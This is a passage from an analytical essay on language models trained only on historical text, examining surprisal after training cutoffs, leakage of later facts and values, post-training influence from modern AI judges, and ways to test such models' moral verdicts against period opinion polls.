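| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

Every vintage model predicts events after its cutoff less well, but a lower ratio does not always mean that a model predicts them better. TypewriterLM and talkie have almost the same figure after their cutoffs, and TypewriterLM's ratio is lower because it predicts the past less well. This comparison is rough, since the two sets of later events differ by 17 years. Llama has the highest ratio, but only 38 of the events happened after its cutoff, and its averages by decade are nearly flat.

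Post-training can change a model's bits per byte more than the cutoff does. Luo and colleagues trained one version of TypewriterLM on 1,030 question-and-answer examples. Its bits per byte on events before 1913 rose from 1.235 to 1.958, a larger increase than the base model shows between past and future events. The ratio of future to past bits per byte stayed at 1.30. So a high bits-per-byte score alone doesn't show that a model lacks knowledge of an event.

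Low surprisal doesn't show that a model knows about an event, either. The same team asked the models to explain events and give the year of each. For events before 1931, the post-trained talkie gave the right year and some other correct information 34.5 percent of the time, while its base model did so only 2.9 percent of the time.

### Why a reference model is needed

Some text is harder for any model to predict. A chronicle of a war has more unfamiliar names than a chronicle of a quiet decade, so a model's surprisal would rise at the war even if its training text covered both. Lazaridou and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each older model with a newer one, because any difficulty in the articles themselves affected both.

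Liu handled the problem for Lüshi-1840 by dividing its bits per character by those of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. The test text was a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927, which was not in Lüshi-1840's training text. It narrates events year by year from 1645 to 1911, so one work covers both sides of the cutoff. The ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, an increase by a factor of 1.38 (95 percent interval 1.33 to 1.44). For four other modern models, the same factor was between 0.99 and 1.01.

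A model that differed from Lüshi-1840 only in its training text would be an even better reference than Qwen, which also differs in size and design. Liu came close to this with three smaller models of 294 million parameters each, which shared an architecture and a training schedule. One was trained on Lüshi-1840's corpus, one on the same corpus without books labelled as Qing, and one on the full corpus plus later court records and 113 later books. These additions made up only 2.7 percent of the text.

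The added records, which begin in the 1820s, made a clear difference. The model that stopped at 1840 had a ratio of 1.33, and the extended model had a ratio of 1.16. The two predicted almost equally well for every decade up to the 1810s, then diverged in the 1820s. A second training run of the 1840 model gave nearly the same ratio, so chance in training explains little of the difference.

The model without Qing books had a ratio of only 1.09 because it predicted the whole Qing history badly, both before and after 1840. A flat curve can therefore result from poor prediction throughout, as well as from the lack of a cutoff. Even after 1840, this model did 17 percent worse than the model with Qing books, though neither had training text about those years. Training on the dynasty's official prose evidently helped, even when the events were new.

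### Why the rise is a ramp

Surprisal rises gradually over decades rather than jumping in the year after the cutoff, and it can start rising before the cutoff. Lüshi-1840's bits per character, relative to the modern model, were lowest for the 1770s, at 0.88. They rose to 0.95 for the 1790s, 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.45 by the end of the dynasty.

The main reason is that most writing about a period comes after it. Liu measured the share of six-character sequences in the test history that also occur in the 1840 model's training text. The share was 17 percent for events up to 1820, when the court chronicles in the corpus end. It fell to 13 percent for the 1820s, 9 percent for the 1840s, and between 2 and 4 percent for later events.

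A second test shows the same delay with people. Educated people in old China had a courtesy name, an extra name that biographies usually give in their first line. Liu had Lüshi-1840 choose each person's courtesy name from four options. It was right 82 percent of the time for people who died before 1800 and 35 percent for people born in 1840 or later. But accuracy had already dropped to 43 percent for those born between 1760 and 1800. They were adults long before the cutoff, but biographers had not yet written about most of them by then.

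The same delay affects moral questions. The training data of a model with a 1930 cutoff contains a great deal about how people judged the railway, but much less about how they came to judge the radio. Text from the last decade before the cutoff mostly records people's first reactions to new things, before they had reconsidered them. Anyone who wants the settled opinion of 1930 on something that arrived in the 1920s may need a model with a later cutoff, but its training data would also reflect other changes after 1930.

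### Topic and wording

A text from after the cutoff can be hard to predict because its subject or its language is unfamiliar. Luo and colleagues separated these causes with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most likely of four endings to an everyday scene, so guessing would score 25 percent. They first used keywords to remove scenes that depend on knowledge or culture from after 1800. This left 5,362 of the 10,042 scenes, on subjects such as cooking, fishing and family life. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite 2,048 of these in the prose of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

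| Model | Older topics, modern wording (percent correct) | Older topics, period prose (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900, base | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2 | 41.2 |

Removing modern topics changed no model's score by more than 1.4 points. Rewriting the scenes in period prose raised the scores of TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 by about 4 points and lowered those of the modern models by 7 and 12. Talkie's further gain of about 1 point is too small to distinguish from chance. Qwen led talkie by 15 points before the rewriting and by less than 2 afterwards. Much of the apparent difference in common sense was therefore a difference in how familiar the language was to each model. However, a modern model wrote the imitation period prose, and the rewriting may have made some scenes easier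 or harder in other ways.

Wording probably doesn't explain most of the rise in the event curves. Wikipedia's editors describe the Battle of Waterloo and the Moon landing in the same modern prose, so the style differs from talkie's training text about equally on both sides of its cutoff. New words for new things are an exception, since they appear mainly in descriptions of later events.

Wording matters especially when someone gets a verdict from a base model by comparing the probabilities of two endings, such as "he has been wronged" and "there is no harm in it". *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, shows that modern models can do worse than random guessing on some questions about filling a gap in an old text. The answers to these questions are long enough for style to decide the result, so a wrong answer in modern style gets a higher probability than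 the authentic one. A vintage model could make the opposite error and favour whichever verdict sounds more like 1930. A researcher would need to test several phrasings of each verdict, matched for length and style, before treating the difference in probability as the model's opinion.

### Whether an explanation in the prompt helps

An unfamiliar word becomes much easier to predict once the model has read it. In Lazaridou and colleagues' news experiment, the older model had a perplexity of about 695 on the 287 newly common words when they first appeared in an article. At a word's second appearance, perplexity was 76 if the first was still within the stretch of text the model could use, and about 2,719 if it was too far back. The gain came largely from copying, which doesn't require understanding what a word such as "Novichok" means.

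They also compared questions with and without a source text. Without one, models asked to name who held government posts in 2019 did worse the earlier their training text ended. But when each question came with a news article containing the answer, a model whose training text ended in 2008 did exactly as well on questions from 2009 as a model trained on another year of news.

The Python test is more demanding because the model has to use what the prompt supplies, not just repeat it. Levine and colleagues ran it on pairs of vintage and modern models with the same architecture and increasing amounts of training. The vintage models lagged far behind the modern ones but improved slowly and steadily with scale. Talkie produced a decoder by changing a plus to a minus, which its builders take as a sign that it understood inverse functions. That is possible, but a single changed character is weak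 evidence, and the names "encode" and "decode" were a strong hint.

Programming also has the advantage that a test can pick out the one working program among 100 attempts, whereas someone who collects 100 moral verdicts on the widower has no such test.

An explanation in the prompt can therefore supply a word or fact the model lacks fairly reliably, but a method only sometimes. These experiments don't show that it can supply a sense of how much something matters, such as company from something without feelings.

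### From predicting text to judging cases

A model that predicts later events poorly may also judge them poorly, because its verdicts come from the same probabilities as any other continuation. If it misreads a description, for example by taking the widower's machine for a gramophone, it will judge the wrong case. But the surprisal curve is not a direct measure of how far to trust a model's verdicts, and a model that is 40 percent worse at predicting later events is not necessarily a worse judge of them.

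But being surprised by an event is different from misjudging its morality. Someone in 1930 would have been astonished to learn that bombers would attack London night after night in 1940, but would have had no trouble condemning an attack on people's homes. People can also disagree about a familiar case. Wiretapping was well known by 1928, when the Supreme Court split five to four over it.

The curves also give the most weight to details that matter least to a verdict. Luo and colleagues included the year in the text they scored, so the date alone adds some bits to a 1913 model's surprisal at an event from 1964. In Lazaridou and colleagues' study, prediction decayed fastest for names and numbers. The restatements of the widower's case contain no dates or proper names, so their surprisal might be quite low even though the situation is new in ways that matter to the verdict.

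The best evidence on the inference comes from classification tasks, where a model labels a text. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) adapted a separate version of a model to each of 36 months of Reddit comments on the news. Each version predicted political comments from its own month about 1 percent better than a version adapted to a mixture of months. But when they trained the models to identify which of five political forums a comment came from, the versions adapted to the matching month had no clear advantage.

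They found out why by looking at single words. Predictions improved disproportionately for names in the news, such as Brett Kavanaugh's in the months around his confirmation to the Supreme Court. About two-thirds of the word pieces whose predictions improved most appeared in more than one forum. When Donald Trump fired Rex Tillerson, his secretary of state, one forum had a sympathetic comment and another an abusive one, and knowing Tillerson's name didn't help tell them apart. Predicting a moral verdict is more like predicting the attitude of a comment than predicting the name in it.

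The labels a model has learned can become outdated even when its command of the language does not. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, compared eight tasks. Over five years, scores fell by as much as 40 points for identifying a politician's party from a tweet, and by as little as 1 point for guessing the rating in a Yelp review. A model that learned the parties from 2015 tweets scored 91 on tweets from that year and 48 on tweets from 2020. Training it on unlabelled 2020 tweets before it learned the parties raised its 2020 score only to 51. Training it on labelled 2020 tweets instead raised that score to 78.

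So most of the loss came from a change in how text relates to labels, and training on more text did little to repair it. Keeping the old link is a failure in a tweet classifier, but it may be what a frozen model is for, because anyone who wants the judgment of 1930 wants the link between description and verdict as it was then. The output is the same in both cases, so whether the link counts as stale or faithfully preserved depends only on what the questioner wanted.

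On some tasks, accuracy hardly falls after the cutoff. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, chose four tasks whose correct answers don't depend on the date, such as finding the names in a sentence and deciding whether a product review is favourable. Models first trained on a large body of general text did not necessarily get worse on later examples, though retraining on recent data still helped. Networks without that general training got much worse. Some of the general text may have come from the same years as the test examples, which would make the result less relevant to a model frozen before those years. Agarwal and Nenkova tested for this overlap and thought it unlikely to explain the result.

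A letter forged with software is probably like the product review, in that the words are new but the features that settle the answer are old. A 1930 model could therefore have trouble with the description and still judge that the forger did wrong. In the widower's case, the features that settle the answer used to occur together and no longer do. No study of decay has tested either kind of case. Luu and colleagues suggest that data on social norms may become outdated, but they didn't measure this, and none of the research on event surprisal scores moral verdicts.

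### A study that could connect the two

The missing study would measure surprisal and judgment on the same cases. The telephone would make a good subject, since researchers could train models on text ending in 1870, before its invention, and others on text ending in 1890 and 1930. The cases would include a man secretly listening to his neighbour's calls, older acts such as opening a sealed letter, and harmless new ones such as ordering groceries by telephone. Researchers would write each case in several period wordings, without names or dates.

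For each case, researchers would measure the surprisal of the description relative to a matched twin, and how often the model's verdict agrees with what people of the time decided, as recorded in statutes, court opinions and newspapers. If surprisal predicts bad judgment, agreement should fall as surprisal rises, even among cases graded equally novel. If a model with an 1870 cutoff assigns a low probability to every sentence about telephones but still condemns eavesdropping on a call and accepts ordering groceries by phone, then high surprisal doesn't imply bad judgment, at least for that kind of case.

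Liu's method of adding text to an otherwise identical corpus could show why a model's verdict is wrong. One copy of the 1870 model would also learn from later technical manuals and telephone directories, which explain the telephone but rarely judge its use. Another would learn from later sermons, trials and letters to editors about it. If the manuals alone correct the verdicts, the model lacked facts, which a questioner could put in the prompt. If only the sermons and trials do, people formed the relevant judgment after 1870, and no model trained only on earlier text could be expected to contain it.

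Each model would need several training runs. Liu's two runs gave nearly identical ratios, but those ratios are averages over hundreds of thousands of characters, and a verdict can depend on the probability of a single word. Training a model with 294 million parameters takes only about four hours on one processor, but a model that small may be too weak to follow the question. The same design would take far more computation at talkie's size.

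The hardest part is choosing which human judgments to use. Judgments from the first months after the telephone's arrival are mostly first reactions, while those from decades later come from people whose idea of privacy the telephone had already changed.

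## Whether a frozen model speaks for its own era

Anyone can look up what people in 1930 wrote about divorce, hanging and wives who took jobs. A model with a 1930 cutoff should match that record before anyone relies on its verdict about a new situation. If its output is favorable to something nearly everyone in 1930 condemned, then its training text was unrepresentative, later ideas got into the model, or it is too weak to reproduce the views it was trained on. Any of these faults would also affect its verdict on the widower's machine, which can't be checked against a record from the time.

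Passing this test would prove less than failing it, because rules that give the same answer for every human friend can still give different answers for the machine. But researchers can measure accuracy on old cases, and a few have started to.

### Talkie and the oldest polls

*Time Machine Experiments* describes the most direct check so far on a vintage model's moral verdicts. The team needed those verdicts for a study of how talking to talkie changes people's view of the past. They had talkie complete 12 sentences on contested subjects such as contraception, capital punishment, euthanasia, sex before marriage and married women's jobs. In talkie's completions, the death penalty for murder was "justifiable", and marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful" because differences of race were hostile to harmony.

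Eight of the sentences came from Gallup questions first asked between the mid-1930s and 1969. For each, the team compared talkie's most frequent verdict with the majority answer in the oldest available poll. The two agreed on five. The abortion question is a poor match because the 1962 poll asked about a specific case, while talkie's sentence is about abortion in general. Without it, the score is five out of seven.

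Five out of eight may sound like a modest success, but a coin would often do as well. The chance of at least five heads in eight tosses is

$$P(X \ge 5) = \frac{56 + 28 + 8 + 1}{2^8} = \frac{93}{256} \approx 0.36$$

where the numbers on top count the ways of getting five, six, seven and eight heads. For five out of seven, the chance is still 23 percent. A score of seven out of eight would have been hard to put down to luck, at 3.5 percent. But with so few questions, even a model that agreed with the public 80 percent of the time would score seven or more only about half the time. The result is therefore compatible with talkie being a good guide to old opinion and with its being no guide at all.

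It also doesn't show that talkie is closer to old opinion than a modern model is. GPT-5.5, the team's comparison model, took the opposite side from talkie on ten of the 12 sentences. It therefore agreed with the polls on one to five of the eight Gallup questions, and could have matched talkie's score of five.

Gallup's polls also all postdate talkie's cutoff, some by more than thirty years, because they began only in 1935. If talkie disagrees with a poll from 1962, the model may be wrong about 1930, or opinion may have changed in the intervening years, which included the Depression and a world war. *Time Machine Experiments* therefore treats the agreement as evidence about talkie's "voice" and not as a test against opinion from its own period. The paper is also inconsistent about which version of talkie it used, since one passage describes a model without instruction tuning and another describes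 an instruction-tuned one. The difference matters because a modern AI helped with talkie's post-training.

Researchers could already make a better comparison by checking the version of Ranke-4B with a 1946 cutoff against Gallup polls from before that date. Gallup had by then been polling Americans for about eleven years. Researchers would first have to find out whether the model's training text includes newspaper reports of the same polls, because a model can repeat a published result without having learned anything about why people held the opinion.

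### Two ways to score a historical answer

*Chronologic* tests models on a much larger scale, with 866 questions built from 187 texts written between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. The team avoided famous authors, whose work modern models may have memorised, and sought out less common perspectives, such as the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and English books printed in Bombay and Tokyo. Some questions require a fact or an inference, and others require the missing part of a passage. The hardest require a new passage written from a stated point of view.

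One of these questions is how important Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to the rise of Western education in India. The question specifies a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist. Basu wrote that Indians had led the way and had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute on education. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial commission of 1882, which gave Macaulay the credit. Both answers are authentic and fall within talkie's training period, so a model can't choose between them just by recognizing the style of old prose.

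The team scored the models in two ways. With likelihood scoring, the model gets a question right if it assigns the authentic answer a higher probability than any wrong one. With free writing, the model writes its own answer, and a version of Claude compares it with authentic and faulty answers. The team set the scale for the hardest questions so that a real passage from the period would average 90.

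| Model | Likelihood: missing text | Likelihood: passages | Likelihood: knowledge | Free writing: missing text | Free writing: passages | Free writing: knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| talkie-1930, post-trained | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| talkie's modern twin, base | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o (2024) | – | – | – | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
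| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | – | – | – | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie's base model did best of the models the team scored by likelihood. The most useful comparison is with its matched twin, which shows that training on old text roughly doubled the score on missing text and on passages. Part of that gain probably comes from style, since many of the wrong answers are modern writing. The scores are also low. Each question has three to seven wrong answers, so guessing would get 12.5 to 25 percent right, and talkie got 24.9 percent on passages, the type of question closest to a moral verdict.

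In free writing, GPT-6 Astra did far better than talkie on all three kinds of question, and even GPT-4o, from 2024, beat talkie on two of them. GPT-6 Astra was also better at imitating a particular year. A separate model trained to date prose placed GPT-6 Astra's answers an average of four years from the target, compared with about 13 years for the post-trained talkie's.

*Chronologic* argues that the two methods measure different abilities. A good score in free writing shows that a model can produce at least one suitable answer, perhaps after a long chain of reasoning. A good likelihood score would show that the model's probabilities match those of the period's writing. A researcher could then measure how the probability of a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the date, the country or the kind of text. For example, fiction may have treated as normal some behaviour that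 conduct books still condemned. The team concludes that no model yet scores well enough for such an experiment.

A frozen model's verdict on the widower depends on the probability it assigns to "he has been wronged" relative to other verdicts, and likelihood measures this ability. Writing one convincing Victorian paragraph about him wouldn't show which verdict Victorians would have favoured. Talkie therefore leads on the more relevant measure, likelihood, but its scores there are too low to support much confidence.

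The test also shows that answers depend heavily on whose view the question asks for. When the team gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong historical settings, its score on passages fell from 68 to 54. A question that asks for "the view of 1922" on Macaulay, without mentioning Basu or the government, omits the information that determines the answer.

### Texts, arguments and populations

People who build and use these models disagree about what they represent. *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024) proposed using them as simulated participants in psychological research. Researchers cannot survey people who have died, but they can give questionnaires to a model trained on those people's writing, and in principle its answers could reflect the psychology of past societies.

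Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, rejects that interpretation. Poibeau argues that the models represent the structure of surviving texts, which literacy, genre and preservation have all distorted, and that they don't simulate minds or populations. Poibeau arranges the possible claims on a "validity ladder", from claims about texts to those about discourse and then populations.

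The widower's case shows how broader claims require more evidence. A claim about texts might be that the books in talkie's corpus usually describe people who take money for affection as deceivers. Researchers can test that by counting, or by measuring how well the model predicts books that its builders held back from training. A claim about discourse might be that people who argued in public before 1931 generally accepted deceit as the objection to paid affection. To support it, a historian would have to read across newspapers, sermons and novels and see what opponents conceded to one another. A claim about a population might be that most adults in 1930 would have condemned the woman who flatters a widower for a wage. That needs evidence, such as polls, votes or jury decisions, about people who never published anything.

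By this standard, *Chronologic* mostly supports claims about texts. Its comparison with Gallup's polls is meant to support a claim about a population, but the result is inconclusive.

Poibeau's distinction still allows people to use a frozen model as a pre-AI judge. To find out whether today's raters have stopped noticing a fault in a flattering machine, it would help to recover an objection that educated people once took seriously, which requires only a claim about discourse. People using the model this way would need a claim about a population only to report that people in general used to think differently.

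A text and its writer's mind may also be less separate than Poibeau suggests. The next sentence of a letter depends on what its writer wants, so a model that predicts letters well has probably learned something about what writers want. This argument works best for people who wrote a great deal, and it doesn't apply to those who wrote nothing.

### Who wrote, and what survived

When Benjamin Breen asked 70 instances of talkie about their age, profession and home, the answers described mostly men, surprisingly often living in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. Res Obscura points out that these profiles closely match the people who published in English in the nineteenth century.

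A view from the past reaches a model only if someone could write it down, a publisher accepted it, a library kept it and a scanner could read it. About 98 percent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and less than a tenth of one percent comes from proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where servants and labourers testified in their own words. Model builders then discard some of the text that survives. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books whose scans scored above 92 for quality, and removed paragraphs shorter than 100 characters to get rid of scanning debris. The length rule presumably also removed many one-line replies from the dialogue in novels.

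The missing people most relevant to the widower's case are those who worked as paid companions. They knew from experience what it is like to be agreeable for a living, and whether the person paying was deceived by it. Employers, relatives worried about an inheritance and comic novelists probably left far more in print about these women than the women did themselves. If a model condemns the companion, it may be repeating what one side of the arrangement thought of the other.

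Printed text also overrepresents views that people were willing to defend in public. An etiquette book records how its author thought readers should treat a lonely uncle, but readers may have treated him quite differently. This may not matter to someone asking about the standard rather than the behaviour, but they should then say that the model's verdict is about the standard.

In an interview with Scientific American, Varnum called biased sources a real challenge and suggested correcting for them by giving some of a model's answers more weight and checking the results against other historical records. Pollsters weight answers in the same way when too few young people respond to a survey, but they need some young respondents to start with. If a corpus contains almost nothing by farm labourers, the extra weight would fall on a few unusual labourers or on what other people wrote about labourers.

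Breen suggests training the same base model to converse using different kinds of text, such as Old Bailey transcripts instead of etiquette manuals. This would be cheap and would show how much a verdict depends on the genre used for that training. The new training couldn't supply views that are missing from the base model's training data.

### A century of opinion in one model

Talkie has named both Herbert Hoover and James Buchanan as the current president of the United States. Hoover held the office in 1930, and Buchanan left it in 1861. Breen describes the model as a free-floating index of ideas from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

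For a moral question, this mixing can be worse than being out of date. English law gave a married woman's wages to her husband until 1870, so writers in 1850 and 1925 would usually disagree about a wife who kept her earnings. A model trained on text from both periods can produce either answer. How often it produces each depends on how much text survives from each decade and on small cues in the prompt that suggest a period. If a researcher samples many answers, the split may look like public disagreement in 1930 when it partly reflects how views changed between 1850 and 1925. If the model blends the two views into a compromise, its answer may be one that no generation held.

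Mixing does little harm where opinion was stable. Writers condemned forged letters in both 1850 and 1925, so a model learns the same lesson from both. The views that matter for the widower may have been less stable, since ideas about marriage, mourning and a father's duties to his children changed over the century.

Breen imagines models trained only on text from a single decade. Each would have a clearer point of view but only a small fraction of the text, and vintage models already have too little. Builders could instead put the year at the start of every training document and let questioners ask for 1929 in particular. *Chronologic* gives reason not to expect too much from this, because training on text from before 1931 doesn't guarantee that a model can tell one decade from another.

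### How later facts get in

A training cutoff is reliable only if the documents are dated correctly. When Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal, the programme he began in 1933. The model could also give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. The builders had filtered out later documents with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. They mention two sources of leakage: misdated modern documents and old books with introductions or footnotes by later editors.

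TypewriterLM's training data was filtered to text from before 1914, but the model could state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to Harvard's catalogue, which gives a single date for a series of volumes. That date may be the year the series began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so a volume that mentions Martin Luther King passed the filter.

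Measured leakage is rare. Luo and colleagues asked the post-trained talkie about 1,025 events from after its cutoff, and it gave correct information that wasn't in the question for about nine of them (0.9 percent). This probably understates the leakage, because a model can't recall everything in its training text. For events from before the cutoff, which the training text should cover far better, the same version gave such information only 53 percent of the time.

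Leaked facts are easier to detect than leaked values, because values rarely have clear dates. Nobody could have known in 1913 that Czechoslovakia would exist, so one correct answer about it proves a leak. But some people in 1913 already thought that women should vote and that husbands should not beat their wives, so a model that returns these opinions may have learned them from its own period. Luo and colleagues warn that TypewriterLM may have absorbed social values from after 1913, and that these are difficult to detect because someone has to draw out particular answers and then judge them.

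Experts find it hard to judge whether an answer is plausible for a past era. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked three experts whether AI-written answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. The experts agreed 79 percent of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance, and they often had to do research before deciding. They struggled, among other things, to decide how ethnocentric an answer had to be to count as plausible.

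Later introductions to old books could convey the values of their own time while mentioning very few facts from it. Suppose an editor in 1975 introduces a Victorian novel from 1860 by regretting its author's treatment of the governess. A program that looks for words like "television" would not flag that page, but a model trained on it would learn a judgment from 1975 alongside the 1860 text.

Liu's method of comparing small models trained on slightly different corpora could also show whether leaving out the suspect documents changes a model's moral verdicts. It would test only documents that someone already suspected.

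### How a modern model shapes the answers

Levine and colleagues post-trained talkie in three stages. They first trained the base model on questions and answers from old reference books, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then gave it new tasks, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers, and trained it towards the answers Claude preferred. Over this stage, Claude's average rating for how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6.

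Claude rated how well talkie followed instructions, not its morals, but a judge's other preferences can affect its ratings. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version of talkie answered in numbered lists, like a web article, though nobody had asked for that. The builders acknowledge that feedback from an AI inevitably makes the model's behaviour anachronistic. They hope to use vintage base models as judges in future.

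This is a problem for a model that people want to use as an independent check on AI. If Claude gave slightly higher ratings to answers that were tactful, balanced or reluctant to condemn, talkie would have become more like Claude in the respect being examined. The experiments on trading ships showed that a little training can cause such a shift. On *Chronologic*'s knowledge questions, the post-trained talkie's likelihood score was 25.1 percent, compared with 44.0 for the base model, so post-training clearly changed more than its conversational style. Levine and colleagues released both versions, so a researcher could put the same moral questions to each and see which way the verdicts shift.

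The old books used in the first stage also affect the result. According to Breen, talkie's base model has good knowledge of the 1920s, but its conversational style is closer to that of the late Victorian period. One of the manuals used to train it in conversation dates from 1859.

### Answers built from period words

Luo and colleagues tried to keep all modern language out of TypewriterLM's post-training. They built each answer from a passage written before 1914. A program accepted an answer only if every word came from that passage or from a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this", though it allowed small corrections for spelling and scanning errors. They made 1,000 examples this way, and Claude Opus wrote a question to fit each answer. People then checked the questions for later knowledge. For another set of nearly 288,000 examples, a version of TypewriterLM wrote the questions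 itself.

The restriction doesn't seem to have ruined TypewriterLM's answers. GPT-4o-mini compared them with answers from GPT-1900, a vintage model trained on answers that a modern AI had written freely, and chose TypewriterLM's 46.5 percent of the time. However, TypewriterLM has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900, so the restriction may have hurt its answers more than this near tie suggests.

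The method keeps out modern vocabulary well, and probably much of modern style. It protects less well against modern values, because the program checks words and not meaning. If a passage from 1880 contains "A wife should obey her husband" and the list of grammatical words includes "not", the program would accept "A wife should not obey her husband".

Selection can also introduce modern views. Luo and colleagues had an AI judge rank the candidate answers by quality and by how well they stood alone, then kept the best. Even if every answer came faithfully from an old book, the judge may have ranked passages higher when they would seem sensible to a modern reader. The selected passages could then give a more agreeable picture of the nineteenth century than a random sample would.

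Using the base model without post-training avoids these problems, but the researcher's present-day wording of the prompt then has some of the influence that post-training would have had.

### Telling a modern model to forget

It would be much cheaper to tell a powerful modern model to act as if it knew nothing after 1930. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well such instructions work in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* When asked directly about something after the pretended cutoff, the three models they tested gave an answer that fitted the earlier date about 82.5 percent of the time. For words whose meaning had changed, such as "TikTok", the rate was 70 percent.

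The models did far worse when the later event influenced the answer but wasn't mentioned in the question. For example, a model with a 2018 cutoff should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as scheduled. The Games were held in 2021 only because of the pandemic. On questions of this kind, the models changed their answers only 19.2 percent of the time.

Most moral questions don't mention the events that shaped present opinion on them. For example, the Second World War, the contraceptive pill and equal-pay laws all helped shape present views on whether a wife should take a job. A model told to ignore the pill can do so when someone asks about the pill, but to ignore its effect on attitudes to women's work, the model would have to identify that effect and remove it from its answer.

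Newer models and better prompts have reduced the failures. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, succeeded on about 70 percent of the indirect questions, while a related model that doesn't reason succeeded on about 15 percent. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it, and GPT-4o's score on a stricter version of the indirect questions rose from 50.5 to 66.4 percent. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step instead halved its score to 25.1 percent. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up the later facts the model is supposed to ignore. Even with the best prompt, another model, Llama 3.3, confirmed about one in ten historical events from after the pretended date.

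Style used to be an obvious weakness too. Underwood and colleagues asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, and a program trained to date prose placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o 20 sample passages instead of one didn't help. Passages from a model trained further on period text fooled the program but not people. When experts saw one authentic passage alongside three AI-written ones, they picked the authentic one 56 percent of the time and the further-trained model's 30 percent.

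*Chronologic* shows that GPT-6 Astra now matches the style of a given year better than talkie does, and that its answers fit the stated point of view far better. It suggests that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that can reason about how the past differs from the present, rather than from models with no knowledge of the present. A frontier model may already be the better choice for a history lesson.

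A modern model prompted to answer as if it were 1930 is still a poor check on whether judgment has changed, because its picture of 1930 comes partly from what people have written about 1930 since. *Chronologic* also found that frontier models exaggerate the ways old prose departs from present-day norms. Their nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" where real people of the time wouldn't have, and the women are too pious. If a model exaggerates the difference between then and now, comparing its "1930" verdicts with today's will show a change in values even where none took place.

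Modern models can also make the past too much like the present. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) used international surveys that asked the same question in the same country in different years, such as Canadians' views on abortion in 1999 and 2022. They had six models estimate what percentage of people gave each answer in each year, for 10,360 pairs of surveys from 72 countries. Where opinion had moved noticeably, a model's two estimates were usually both closer to the real result from just one of the years. Each estimate was closer to its own year's result in only 9 to 15 percent of the pairs. Naming the year in the question helped about as often as it hurt, though it helped with the older survey when opinion had changed a great deal.

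These surveys go back only to 1985, and modern models have read far more about the years since then than about 1930. They also measure the opinions of populations, which makes them a better standard than eight Gallup questions. The years they cover overlap with the cutoffs of ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, the families with one model per year. Researchers could therefore ask a model with a 1999 cutoff and one with a 2022 cutoff the same question about abortion, and see whether the difference between their answers matches the change in Canadian opinion. Models of this size may be too weak to estimate percentages, but the probabilities they assign to each answer would still show whether a true cutoff moves a model's values in the same direction as public opinion.

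## Telling a grounded verdict from an arbitrary one

Researchers can test whether a verdict is arbitrary by changing things unrelated to the era's values. They can repeat the question, reword it, or train a new model from another random seed, and see whether the verdict on the widower's machine stays the same. Testing whether the verdict depends on those values is harder, because researchers have to alter the training text and train the model again.

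### Asking the same question again

Software picks each word of a language model's answer at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so a single answer may be a fluke. *Time Machine Experiments* describes how its team collected verdicts from talkie. They gave it an unfinished sentence, such as "The death penalty for a person who has committed murder is", and instructed it to complete the sentence with a one-word judgment. They then inserted that word and had talkie continue from "The reason is that", in at most twelve words. They did this 25 times for each of the 12 sentences, and once more with the software always choosing the most probable word.

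They settled on this procedure after others failed. The people in their study saw sentences that continued with "because", but when talkie was given that word, it restated its verdict as the reason. Telling it to avoid circular reasoning didn't help, and parts of the instruction appeared in its answers.

The reasons almost never repeated, so the team could count only the verdicts. On euthanasia and the physical punishment of children, talkie's draws included verdicts on both sides. Participants had to guess one fixed answer per sentence, so the team read through the draws and picked one, usually from the majority side. Participants who learned that talkie's answer on spanking was "justifiable" did not see the draws with the opposite verdict.

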